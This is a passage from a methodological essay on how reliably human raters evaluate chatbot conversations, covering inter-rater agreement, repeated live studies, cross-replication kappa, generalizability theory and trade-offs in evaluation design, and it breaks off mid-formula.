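ABC-Eval's readers agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the general qualities. They agreed about as much when scoring each conversation on a scale as when choosing between two conversations, except on overall quality, where they agreed more when choosing.

The result makes sense. A reader who thinks the chatbot contradicted itself can point to the two statements, but scoring its consistency from 1 to 5 also requires deciding how much one contradiction should lower the score, and people will differ on that. But the study describes its practice and screening only for the behaviour tasks, so some of the advantage may come from better preparation. The size of the task also seems to matter. Alpha was 0.18 in an early pilot where annotators handled four to nine labels at a time, and 0.49 after the researchers split the work into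 tasks of one to four labels. But the rise was smaller among annotators with graduate-level education, from 0.39 to 0.50, and each pilot used only a handful of conversations.

A follow-up study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), compared the two sets of human labels for nine behaviours in 1,634 chatbot replies from the twice-rated conversations. Raw agreement ranged from 77% to 95%. The paper does not correct these figures for chance, but it reports F1 scores, which here give the share of one reader's labels that the other reader matched. Adding the F1 scores for "present" and "absent" and subtracting 1 gives Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The table shows six of the behaviours, and the other three all have a pi of 0.44.

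| Behaviour | Replies flagged in one reading (average) | Flagged in both | Raw agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an incorrect fact | 122 | 83 | 95% | 0.65 |
| Ignores the user | 170 | 105 | 92% | 0.57 |
| Repeats itself | 129 | 76 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Shows empathy | 618 | 431 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Goes off topic | 261 | 142 | 85% | 0.46 |
| Contradicts itself | 101 | 45 | 93% | 0.41 |

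Raw agreement between readers was lowest on empathy and among the highest on self-contradiction, but after correction for chance, readers agreed more on empathy. Self-contradictions were rare, so most of the 93% raw agreement on them comes from replies that neither reader flagged. When one reader flagged a contradiction, the other flagged the same reply less than half the time. Even for incorrect facts, the label with the highest chance-corrected agreement, the score was just below the 0.67 that content analysts usually require for tentative conclusions. Readers agreed more on specific labels than on general scales in this study, but a single reader's flags were still unreliable.

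These results are also from 2022 and 2023, and the chatbots were even older. They made commonsense errors in 15% to 20% of their replies. Current models make such mistakes far less often, which makes agreement harder to measure. If a model contradicted itself in one reply out of 200, a sample of this size would contain only about eight contradictions.

### Agreement in other transcript studies

General judgments of quality produced low agreement in two larger datasets. Ghazarian and colleagues built one of them, ConTurE, from 119 written conversations with chatbots. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each reply 0 (dislike), 1 (somewhat like) or 2 (like), and alpha was 0.31. The instructions may partly explain the low agreement, since workers had to consider both how relevant and how interesting a reply was, and many replies are relevant but dull. If 0.31 is roughly the reliability of one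 worker's score, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.57 for the average of three. The researchers used the majority score instead of the average, and one of them broke ties.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people judge each item. Professional writers scripted both sides of everyday conversations, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. At each point in a script, a language model wrote its own version of the next turn. Annotators saw the conversation so far and both versions, without knowing which was the writer's. They rated how similar the two were in content and in style, and whether the model's version was a reasonable way to continue. The dataset, UPHELD, contains over 30,000 sets of five ratings. All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.33.

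Full agreement among five people is a strict standard. If each independently chose the more popular of two labels 76% of the time, all five would agree on only about a quarter of items, although any two of them would agree on about 64%. The share of unanimous items can't be compared between studies with different numbers of raters, so the kappa of 0.33 is more useful.

Five ratings per item also show which items are contested, which a single rating cannot. A model judge scoring on a scale matched the annotators' most popular answer on 63% of the unanimous items, but on only 34% of those where no more than two annotators agreed. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. The lower match rate may also arise because the most popular answer is less stable when only two of five people chose it, and another five might well have chosen differently.

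UPHELD replaced one of its comparison scales with a yes/no question after annotators in a pilot struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. ABC-Eval also favors yes/no labels.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for models that converse by voice. In one format, people heard two anonymous models respond to the same recorded user and chose the better one. In the other, they heard one model and checked its response against a list of yes/no criteria. People agreed with each other more often on the winner than on the criteria. The paper reports agreement rates that are not corrected for chance, but the pairwise format was also at a disadvantage because the software deliberately matched models of similar strength.

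The two studies differ in what people compared. ABC-Eval's readers chose between two long conversations that the same student had held with two chatbots, and the student could talk about different things in each. MTalk-Bench's listeners compared responses to the same words and were told which ability to judge, such as recognising emotion in a voice. A comparison is easier when everything except the model stays the same. Du and colleagues also warn that both formats give reliable results only when the gap between two models is large.

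Several recent studies report higher agreement:

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ghazarian and colleagues | How much they liked a reply, from 0 to 2 | alpha 0.31 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Content, style and reasonableness of a model's next turn | mean kappa 0.33 |
| *MSI-Bench* | Whether a voice assistant's response met specific criteria | kappa 0.56 |
| *T1-Bench* | Helpfulness and coherence of an agent's conversation, from 1 to 5 | alpha 0.66 and 0.69 |
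| *Ask or Answer* | Quality of replies to health misinformation, in half-point steps | pi 0.63 to 0.78 |

The coefficients and materials differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The table does not show that specific questions consistently produce higher agreement than general ones. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks for users, used broad five-point scales like those that did poorly in ABC-Eval. Its figures were higher, perhaps partly because it is easy to tell an agent that completes a task from one that fails. *MSI-Bench* (2026) used narrow pass/fail criteria, but its online workers reached only 0.56. The highest figure, 0.78, came from the three doctoral students in *Ask or Answer*, who had practised on ten samples. Luo and Laban also found high agreement between two trained annotators, but the effect of training is hard to isolate when the tasks differ so much.

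### Eighteen ratings of a conversation about films

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* gives the most detailed account of how reliability varies with the quality being rated. The researchers recruited 124 online workers to read 200 text conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Workers imagined being the person looking for a film and rated each conversation they read from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust, novelty and rapport. Removing careless submissions left 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

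Differences between the conversations accounted for an estimated 0.12 to 0.30 of the variance in single ratings, with the lowest share for humanness and the highest for accuracy and satisfaction. When about five ratings were averaged, the share rose to between 0.41 and 0.69. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take ten readers per conversation for accuracy and about thirty for humanness.

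The conversations were between two humans, although the questionnaire was designed for chatbots. This matters most for humanness. The recommenders were all people, so they probably differed little in how human they seemed, which would make reliability low however carefully readers judged them. Transcripts that mixed awkward chatbots with fluent ones might give a much higher figure. The low result therefore does not show that readers are bad at judging whether a chatbot seems human.

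Ratings of the 18 qualities also overlapped heavily. Conversations that scored well on satisfaction also scored well on trust and intention to use, and those that scored well on accuracy also scored well on usefulness and ease of use. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a reader's overall impression influences every rating. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction overlapped less with the other qualities.

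A halo effect would change what the agreement figures mean. Two readers could agree about accuracy because both liked the conversation, without checking whether the recommendations fitted the request. High correlations between the qualities can't establish a halo effect, because good recommendations also make a conversation more useful and satisfying. The same readers also gave all 18 ratings of a conversation, so one person's mood could raise or lower all of them. A better test would have a different group of readers rate each quality. If the correlations stayed as high, the qualities probably do go together in the conversations themselves.

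### An intraclass correlation of zero

The film study also reports a puzzling result. For 17 of the 18 qualities, another measure of single-rating reliability, ICC(1), was 0.00. The researchers' explanation is that some readers were consistently harsher than others, which hid the real differences between conversations until a second model took severity into account. The formulas do not support this:

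ICC(1) = conversation variance / (conversation variance + residual variance)

single-rating reliability = conversation variance / (conversation variance + rater variance + residual variance)

The first formula is equivalent to ICC(1,1), so it counts rater severity as residual variance. The second formula estimates severity separately but adds it back into the total variance. Suppose conversations account for 30% of the variance, severity for 30% and everything else for 40%. The first formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 0.30, and the second gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.30. To remove the effect of severity, the researchers would have had to leave severity variance out of the total, which would give 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43.

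Differences in rater severity can make ICC(1) lower than the other measure when the same few raters score everything, as in Shrout and Fleiss's example, where the two values were 0.17 and 0.29. But each worker in the film study read only about nine of the 200 conversations, and with so little overlap, this effect would reduce the estimated conversation variance by less than 1% of the rater variance. Chance is also an implausible explanation. If the true value were 0.30, an estimate from 200 conversations with five readers each would have a standard error of about 0.035, so an estimate of zero would be more than eight standard errors too low.

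Two other results suggest that the zeros are wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, which severity also lowers, ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, close to the second model's figures. And for transparency, the one quality with an ICC(1) above zero, the two measures agreed at 0.22, as they should have for all 18 qualities. The most likely cause is a fault in fitting the first model, such as software that stopped at a variance of zero. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check.

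The study's main advice still holds, because a reliability of 0.12 to 0.30 is too low to trust one reader's score. Its claim that readers agreed on the order of the conversations but differed in severity remains unproven, because neither formula removes severity from the total.

### One record of many possible conversations

Even perfect agreement among readers would apply only to the transcript they read. It would not show how another conversation with the same model would have gone, or whether the person who held this one would have given the same score.

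The choice of conversations can matter more than the number of readers. UPHELD took the earlier turns from the human script at every point, so a model's poor reply never affected what came next. In a real chat, the user might have become confused or given up. Readers can judge single replies like these consistently and still have no evidence of how the model recovers from its own mistakes.

Readers in the ABC-Eval study found almost no insulting or hateful replies in the 400 transcripts. But the students who held those conversations were cooperative, and the researchers note that similar chatbots reliably produced offensive language when users provoked them. A few conversations with hostile users might have revealed this problem, which more readers of the same transcripts could not have found.

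## The case for having each rater hold the conversation

Many researchers think each rater should hold and score their own conversation, because people experience a chatbot by talking to it. A transcript gives only indirect evidence of whether the user felt understood or would want to talk to the chatbot again. On this view, researchers should test reliability by repeating the whole study and comparing the systems' average scores.

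Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) say in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that inter-rater agreement has no meaning for their questionnaire about how reliable a chatbot seemed. One of its ten statements is that the user managed to get more accurate answers by asking for them. Someone watching the session can report their own impression of this, but not the participant's. Participants may also know things that hired readers don't. Each of the study's 193 participants asked about subjects they knew or could easily check, such as their own profession, which gave them a better chance of spotting a subtle invention.

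The argument is stronger for judgments about a user's experience than for judgments of fact. The user's answer settles whether they felt understood, but whether a chatbot's claim was true does not depend on who was in the conversation. Müller and colleagues also accept that users can't report errors they fail to notice.

Ratings of feelings also need evidence of reliability. Müller and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. This statistic differs from Krippendorff's alpha and measures how closely answers to the ten statements correlate. They note that trick questions in the study made scores vary more, which tends to raise Cronbach's alpha. The reported value comes from single sittings, so it can't show whether the same person would give the same chatbot a similar score after another conversation. They leave that test to future work.

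### A live study, run twice

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, by Tianbo Ji and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to show reliability by repetition. The researchers tested five chatbots, each with and without a persona (a few sentences describing a made-up personality), which made ten systems. The procedure had six steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk chats with six chatbots in random order, without knowing which is which. Five come from the ten under test, and the sixth is deliberately bad.
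2. Before each chat, the worker chooses any topic. They then send at least ten messages.
3. After each chat, the worker marks from 0 to 100 how far they agree with seven statements, for example that the chatbot was fun to talk to or kept repeating itself.
4. The researchers compare the worker's ratings of the bad chatbot with their ratings of the other five. They discard the data of any worker who did not rate it significantly lower (p below 0.05).
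5. They reverse the scores for negative statements, subtract the worker's own average from each score and divide by the worker's standard deviation. This is meant to remove differences in severity.
6. They average the standardised scores for each system.

The bad chatbot ignores the user's message, picks random lines from old dialogues, and replaces some of the words with words from another dialogue. Workers don't have to agree with each other or with an answer key to pass this check. It also catches workers who give everything high marks, which a check that used only conversations known to be good would miss. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 139 of 248. Workers received $0.99 for six conversations of about six and a half minutes each, or roughly $1.50 an hour. The pay may help explain why so many failed.

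A worker who passes the check can tell conversation from gibberish, but may not be able to tell two good chatbots apart. An attentive worker could also fail the check by judging the ordinary chatbots almost as bad as the gibberish, which was quite possible with systems this weak.

Standardising also has drawbacks. It removes anything that consistently raises one person's scores, including a talent for asking clear questions. Each worker talked to only five of the ten systems, so someone who happened to get the weaker ones would have their scores adjusted upwards. Random assignment evens this out over many workers, but having every worker try every system is safer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) makes a similar point about machine translation, where a lenient rater can raise one system's score by rating more of its output than of the others'.

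Ji and colleagues first compared pairs of workers who rated the same set of chatbots. Among workers who passed the check, the correlation between two workers' ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Among those who failed, correlations were spread almost evenly over the possible range. If the calculation included the bad chatbot, workers who passed would agree partly because the check had selected workers who disliked it.

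The main result is a correlation of 0.969 between the ten systems' average scores in the two runs. The researchers also tested every pair of systems for a significant difference, and the two runs led to the same conclusion for 84% of pairs at p < 0.1 and 82% at p < 0.05.

### What a correlation of 0.969 leaves out

| System | Standardised score, run 1 | Standardised score, run 2 | Raw score, run 1 | Raw score, run 2 |
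|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder | 0.534 | 0.455 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Poly-Encoder | 0.419 | 0.344 | 50.4 | 49.1 |
| Bi-Encoder with persona | 0.318 | 0.423 | 45.5 | 50.6 |
| Memory network | 0.262 | 0.245 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| Memory network with persona | 0.189 | 0.154 | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| Poly-Encoder with persona | 0.173 | 0.260 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.087 | 0.002 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with persona | −0.201 | −0.258 | 29.4 | 30.9 |
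| LSTM with persona | −0.217 | −0.218 | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| LSTM | −0.243 | −0.202 | 29.0 | 31.7 |

The systems fall into a better group of six and a worse group of four, and both runs separated the groups cleanly. That gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.84 between runs, even if the scores within each group were unrelated from one run to the next. Among the top six, the correlation between runs is 0.82. The bottom three finished in reverse order in the second run, but their scores were so close that this means little.

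The 84% figure has the same weakness. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so the two runs agreed on about 38 of them. In 24 of those pairs, the two systems come from different groups. If those all differed significantly in both runs, the runs agreed on only 14 of the other 21 pairs, or two thirds, in which both systems come from the same group. A researcher choosing between current models usually faces this harder kind of comparison.

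The correlation is also imprecise because there are only ten systems, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.99. A third run, in which workers had to discuss an assigned topic, correlated at 0.984 with the first. This is higher than the correlation for the exact repeat, so the correlation was not a sensitive test of whether the procedure had changed.

Correlation also doesn't detect shifts in the overall level of scores. Eight of the ten raw averages rose in the second run, and the overall mean went from 39.4 to 41.9. If a buyer had required a score of at least 45, three systems would have passed in the first run and five in the second. Standardised scores can't reveal a general rise, because they show only how each system compares with the others that the same worker tried.

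Researchers who repeat a study should therefore report more than a correlation. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) compares an original study with its repeat by how much each score changed, how well the sets of scores correlate, and how many findings the repeat confirmed. It measures the change in each score with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. In Ji's raw scores, the coefficient without the small-sample correction ranges from about 1% for the Bi-Encoder to 11% for the Poly-Encoder with persona.

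The result still has value, because two sets of strangers, talking about whatever they liked, produced nearly the same broad ranking for under $250 a run. But it applies to averages, each taken over about 95 conversations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.969 at that sample size implies a reliability of only about 0.25 for one person's overall score.

### The search for a newer repeat

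All ten systems are long out of date, and no repeat of this kind with current models seems to have been published. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (Graham, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest successor to Ji's study, a 2024 competition. It used the same rating method and the same kind of bad chatbot, but every worker talked to all seven systems, on topics taken from podcast episodes. One system won outright, one came last and the other five tied. Only 17.6% of the 476 workers passed the check, and the organisers do not report a second run. The systems' scores were closer together than in Ji's study, so a repeat would have been a harder test.

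Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, also hold that agreement between raters does not apply to live chats. They compared the same two models three times and found a significant difference each time, but they had chosen a pair that earlier results showed to be clearly different. For a closer pair, the difference was significant in one live format but not in two others. The models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

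For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a large live study of newer models, researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US to evaluate 28 models. That sample is large enough that researchers could split it randomly in half and compare the two halves' rankings. This would cost less than a second run and partly substitute for it, but it would miss changes over time in the models or the pool of participants.

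Small live studies give much less reliable results. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025), current and former postgraduates held and rated their own chats with four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Five people tested each model in each language and type of task. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, two models' average scores in any one language and task would need to differ by about 1.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

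### Can participants tell systems apart better than readers?

A repeatable method can also be poor at detecting differences. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, by Eric Smith and colleagues, compared the sensitivity of live and transcript-based formats. The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three versions they expected to be worse: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one with no fine-tuning on dialogues. They treated a format as more sensitive if the full BlenderBot won more often. The table gives its win rates on which chatbot people would prefer to talk to.

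| Format | Against the version with short replies | Against the smaller version | Against the version without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Live: mark each reply from one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Live: score the whole chat from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Reading: choose between two people's chats | 77% | 56% | 70% |

No format was best for every comparison. Readers were slightly better at detecting the difference in length, which is easy to see when two whole conversations are next to each other. Participants who chose between replies were much better at detecting the difference in fine-tuning. The gap was even wider when raters judged which chatbot sounded more human, with win rates of 93% for these participants and 54% for readers. Smith and colleagues suggest that readers can more easily miss a reply that makes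 no sense, which is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation.

This is good evidence for live evaluation, but taking part may not fully explain the result. Participants in that format also saw two replies to the same message, while readers compared conversations that had gone in different directions. Participants who scored one chatbot at a time lacked this advantage, and they did about as well as readers on preference (71% against 70%) but better on humanness (73% against 54%). In addition, the 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival. It won 82% of individual turns on preference and 84% on humanness.

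A higher win rate doesn't always mean a better measurement. If people choose long replies because length looks like effort, a format that makes length more obvious will increase the long-winded chatbot's win rate.

Smith and colleagues also found that live scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available, so they tested all four chatbots at the same time. When they divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of workers' time, win rates from scoring whole live chats had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points between blocks, compared with 6 to 9 for reading pairs of transcripts in which chatbots talked to themselves. Much of the difference arises because a live chat takes longer and yields only one overall score, so each block contains fewer scores. Participant ratings can still be precise, but they need more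 hours of work.

### Agreement across separate conversations

Having two raters hold separate conversations with the same chatbot and comparing their scores costs less than repeating a whole study. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) compared their scores from separate conversations and also their ratings of shared transcripts. Each played two fictional patients with depression, then answered yes/no questions about the chatbot, such as whether it showed empathy and whether it recommended human help when the patient mentioned suicide.

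Cohen's kappa was 0.81 to 0.87 when both raters scored the same transcripts and 0.69 to 0.82 when they had separate conversations. The ranges overlap, but the first comes from two transcripts and the second from four conversations in total, with two chatbots. Four conversations are far too few to estimate how much chatbots vary from one chat to the next, so the small drop in agreement doesn't show that having separate conversations matters little.

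The questions also made agreement easier. Some were about fixed facts that no conversation could change, such as whether the chatbot was free or worked on a phone. In the main study, which covered four other chatbots, 19 of the 25 items in the results table received the same answer in all four ratings of each chatbot. Kappa does not fully correct for this if the calculation combines different questions. Two raters who know that every chatbot is free and that none discloses its training data will agree on a yes and a no without reading the conversation.

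The raters had also designed the questionnaire together, and they asked set questions in their chats, including whether the chatbot was the patient's friend. This made their conversations more alike than two strangers' would be. A more informative version would use dozens of chatbots and patients, and only questions whose answers can change between chats.

### Cross-replication kappa

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a statistic for comparing individual ratings from two runs of a study. Cross-replication kappa has the same structure as the other chance-corrected coefficients:

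κₓ(X, Y) = 1 − d_o(X, Y) / d_e(X, Y)

Here d_o is the average disagreement between a rating from run X and a rating from run Y of the same item. The baseline, d_e, is the average disagreement between any rating from X and any rating from Y, whatever the items. With n items, R ratings per item in run X and S in run Y:

d_o = (1 / nRS) × the sum of D(x_ri, y_si) over all items i and all pairs of raters r and s

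d_e = (1 / n²RS) × the sum of D(x_ri, y_sj) over all pairs of items i and j and all pairs of raters r and s

D is the distance between two ratings, as in Krippendorff's alpha. If each run has one label per item, the result is Cohen's kappa.

Because d_o compares actual scores, the coefficient falls when one run's scores are higher overall. That difference alone would not lower a correlation. With Ji's ten systems as items and their raw averages as ratings, cross-replication kappa is about 0.91, while the correlation between the same averages is 0.96.

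Raters who disagree within each run will also disagree between runs, even if the repeat is perfect. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement within the runs:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

where IRR is the inter-rater reliability within a run. They tested this on four million judgments of facial expressions, for which people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos. For awe, agreement was only 0.12 within both Mexico City and Budapest and 0.08 between them, but the normalised figure was 0.69. The label was hard to apply, and the two cities applied it fairly similarly. Contentment was the opposite case. Agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. Each group was fairly consistent, but about different faces.

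The formula works only if raters in both runs score the same items, but two runs of a live study have no conversations in common. The item must therefore be a combination of system and scenario, such as one chatbot and a user who wants to dispute a bill. Ten chatbots and 20 scenarios would make 200 items. If three people per run each held their own conversation for every item, each run would need 600 conversations, and each item would provide nine pairs of scores to compare between runs. In Ji's study, workers chose their own topics, so only the system could serve as the item.

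When each rater holds their own conversation, agreement within a run depends on differences between chats as well as between raters. Suppose agreement is 0.30 within both runs and 0.28 between them. The normalised figure is 0.28/0.30, or 0.93, so the second run reproduced the first about as well as the variation within each run allowed. If agreement between the runs were only 0.10, the normalised figure would be 0.33, and the researchers should check whether the provider had updated a model or the second group of participants wanted something different. To find out why agreement within a run was only 0.30, they would have to split the variance into components.

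## The case for repeating conversations and splitting up the variance

Some researchers treat the conversation as a source of variation in scores, like the rater. They run several conversations for each system and scenario, have several raters score each one, and estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from each source. They are trying to learn both how the next conversation would have gone, which shared transcripts can't show, and why scores within each run differ so much, which a repeated live study leaves unexplained.

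With enough repeats, this approach can show how much raters, conversations and systems usually contribute to differences in scores, though it can't explain why one rater gave a 4 and another a 2 after separate chats. Researchers can use these estimates to decide what to pay for next. If scores vary mostly because conversations go differently, a second reader for each transcript is a poor use of money. More conversations with the same few readers won't help much if the readers are the main source of variation. Researchers can also use the estimates to answer all three questions about reliability: whether readers agree, whether another conversation would score the same, and whether a repeat of the study would rank the systems in the same order.

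### Generalizability theory

The method comes from educational testing. Classical test theory splits a score into a true value and a single error. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error into parts with different causes.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the theory to a Chinese exam. Thirty students each completed four writing tasks, and two human raters and seven language models scored all 120 pieces. The students are the "object of measurement", because the exam is supposed to tell them apart. Tasks and raters are "facets", meaning conditions that could have been different. A student might have scored higher on another task or with a more generous rater, and the theory is used to estimate how much each facet affects the scores. The human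 raters were more reliable than the models overall, though the models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

In a generalizability study, or G study, researchers collect scores in a design with enough overlap to estimate the variance from each source. In a decision study, or D study, they then use those estimates, without collecting new data, to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with twice as many tasks and half as many raters.

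Researchers must also decide which facets are random and which are fixed. A facet is random if its members stand for a larger pool, such as twenty scenarios that represent everything users might ask. It is fixed if only those members matter, such as the twenty types of request a company cares about. Differences in how systems do on particular scenarios count as error if scenarios are random and as real differences if they are fixed. For example, to judge how reliably an average over six benchmarks ranks models, *AI Cartography* (2026) counts as error any effect that moves a model up on one benchmark and down on another.

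### A model that includes the conversation

For chatbots, the object of measurement is usually the system. If every system faces the same scenarios, a score has these parts:

score = overall average + s + c + sc + k + r + sr + e

The table explains each part and gives an invented variance for scores on a five-point scale.

| Part | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| s | How good the system is | 0.20 |
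| c | How easy the scenario is for every system | not needed for ranking |
| sc | How well this system suits this scenario | 0.10 |
| k | How this particular conversation went | 0.40 |
| r | The rater's severity | 0.15 |
| sr | The rater's liking for this system | 0.02 |
| e | Everything else, including the rater's taste in single conversations | 0.60 |

Each conversation belongs to one system and one scenario, so conversations are nested within system-scenario pairs. The conversation variance, V(k), measures how much quality varies across repeated runs of the same system on the same scenario.

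Suppose each system goes through n scenarios with m conversations per scenario, and the same q raters read everything. The error variance of a system's average is then

error = V(sc)/n + V(k)/(nm) + V(sr)/q + V(e)/(nmq)

and the reliability coefficient is

reliability = V(s) / (V(s) + error)

Each source contributes less error only when researchers sample more of that source. A hundred more conversations would make the second and fourth terms very small, but V(sr)/q would stay the same because the readers would be the same. With a single reader, the invented variances give a reliability of at most 0.20/0.22, or 0.91, however many conversations the reader scores.

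This error excludes reader severity and scenario difficulty, because a harsh reader who scores every system lowers all their scores equally, as does a hard scenario given to every system. Both matter if the scores have to meet a fixed standard, and the error then gains V(r)/q and V(c)/n. The coefficient for rankings is called the generalizability coefficient, and the one that includes these two terms is the dependability coefficient. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports both for seven language models that scored the same set of calls. On average, only 34% of the variance in a single model's scores came from differences between the calls, although for sentiment it was 74%. Averaging the seven models' scores improves reliability only if the scores have enough in common and the models' individual errors partly cancel.

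### How overlap separates the sources

Researchers usually estimate the variances with software, but the reasoning is simple. When pairs of scores share some parts and differ in others, half the average squared gap between the two scores in a pair equals the variance of the parts that differ.

| Pair of scores | Parts that differ | Half the average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, same transcript | r, sr, e | 0.77 |
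| One reader, two runs of the same scenario with the same system | k, e | 1.00 |
| Two readers, each with a different run | k, r, sr, e | 1.17 |

The conversation variance is the third figure minus the first, or 0.40. The third minus the second is 0.17, the combined variance from the rater's severity and the rater's liking for the system. Having the same raters score several systems separates these two sources.

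When each rater holds and scores only their own conversation, the first two kinds of pair don't exist. Researchers can compute the 1.17, but they can't tell how much of it comes from conversations and how much from raters. If each scenario also occurs only once per system, sc can't be separated from the rest either, and the total is 1.27. If each rater tries every system, researchers can estimate severity separately, but k, sr and e remain mixed together.

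Researchers can still estimate how reliable a live study's averages are, because the calculation needs only the merged total. Ji and colleagues effectively did this in their repeated study. But they can't tell from a merged total of 1.27 whether to train the raters, hire more of them or tighten the scenarios.

The invented variances also show how much a reliability figure depends on what is being compared. Leaving aside differences in scenario difficulty, two readers of the same transcript would have an agreement of 0.70/1.47, or 0.48. For two people who each had their own chat with the same system on the same scenario, it would be 0.30/1.47, or 0.20. Averages over many conversations can be far more reliable than single ratings of either kind.

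### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong for ratings. The many-facet Rasch model drops this assumption. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to study how language models rate hate speech. Their model predicts the odds that a rater chooses one response instead of the response just below it:

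log(probability of response k / probability of response k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how difficult the survey question is to endorse, α is the rater's severity and τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to response k. For conversations, θ would be quality. The model gives each conversation a score adjusted for the severity of its raters, while generalizability theory only estimates how much raters differ in general.

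It can also reveal problems that agreement figures miss. The thresholds should rise with each response, so that "strongly agree" takes more of the quality being rated than "agree". When nine language models rated comments for calls to violence, they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), but the thresholds were out of order, so the five responses didn't form a proper scale.

The Rasch model also needs overlapping ratings. If each rater scores only their own conversation, adding one to θ and one to α leaves the equation unchanged, so the model can't separate the two.

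### A budget of 100 ratings per system

With the invented variances, researchers can compare designs before they collect anything. Each of the three designs below uses 100 ratings per system.

| Design for each system | sc | k | r and sr | e | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, one conversation each, read by the same five raters for every system | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.85 |
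| 20 scenarios, five conversations each, a different rater for each conversation | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0017 | 0.006 | 0.0167 | 0.92 |
| 100 scenarios, one conversation each, a different rater for each | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0017 | 0.006 | 0.0127 | 0.94 |

The first design is the weakest because it has only 20 conversations to average over. Having five people read each one reduces the residual error, but so does any other way of collecting 100 ratings. The third design is the best, even though researchers can't calculate agreement between raters from it because no two raters see the same conversation.

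Reliability also depends on how different the systems are. If V(s) were 0.05 instead of 0.20, reliability would fall to 0.59 in the first design and 0.80 in the third, even though the error stayed the same. For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) advises reporting the variance components next to the coefficient. The smallest difference the study can detect is often more useful. Two systems' averages would need to differ by about 0.52 points in the first design, or 0.31 in the third, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

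The order of the designs doesn't depend much on the invented value for severity. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models for language teaching, differences in severity made up 27% to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings of the test items, against about 10% here. Raising V(r) to 0.57 would bring severity's share here to 30%. The third design's reliability would drop only to 0.92, and the first design's would stay at 0.85, because severity cancels when the same people read everything. If scores were compared with a fixed standard, however, the five-reader design's reliability would fall to 0.57, even without counting differences in scenario difficulty.

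### What the extra conversations cost

The comparison so far counts only ratings, but the third design also needs 100 conversations per system instead of 20. Suppose reading and scoring a transcript takes one unit of work and holding a conversation takes h units. The first design then takes 20h + 100 units per system, and the third takes 100h + 100.

At equal cost, the single-reader design loses its advantage as conversations become more expensive. At h = 2, the first design costs 140 units, which would pay for about 47 conversations with one reader each, giving a reliability of 0.88. At h = 4, the first design costs 180 units, enough for 36 single-reader conversations, and the two designs tie at 0.85. At h = 10, the single-reader design's reliability drops to 0.81.

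There is a better compromise. If every conversation uses a new scenario and new readers, the most efficient number of readers per conversation is

√(h × (V(r) + V(sr) + V(e)) / (V(sc) + V(k))) = √(h × 0.77 / 0.50)

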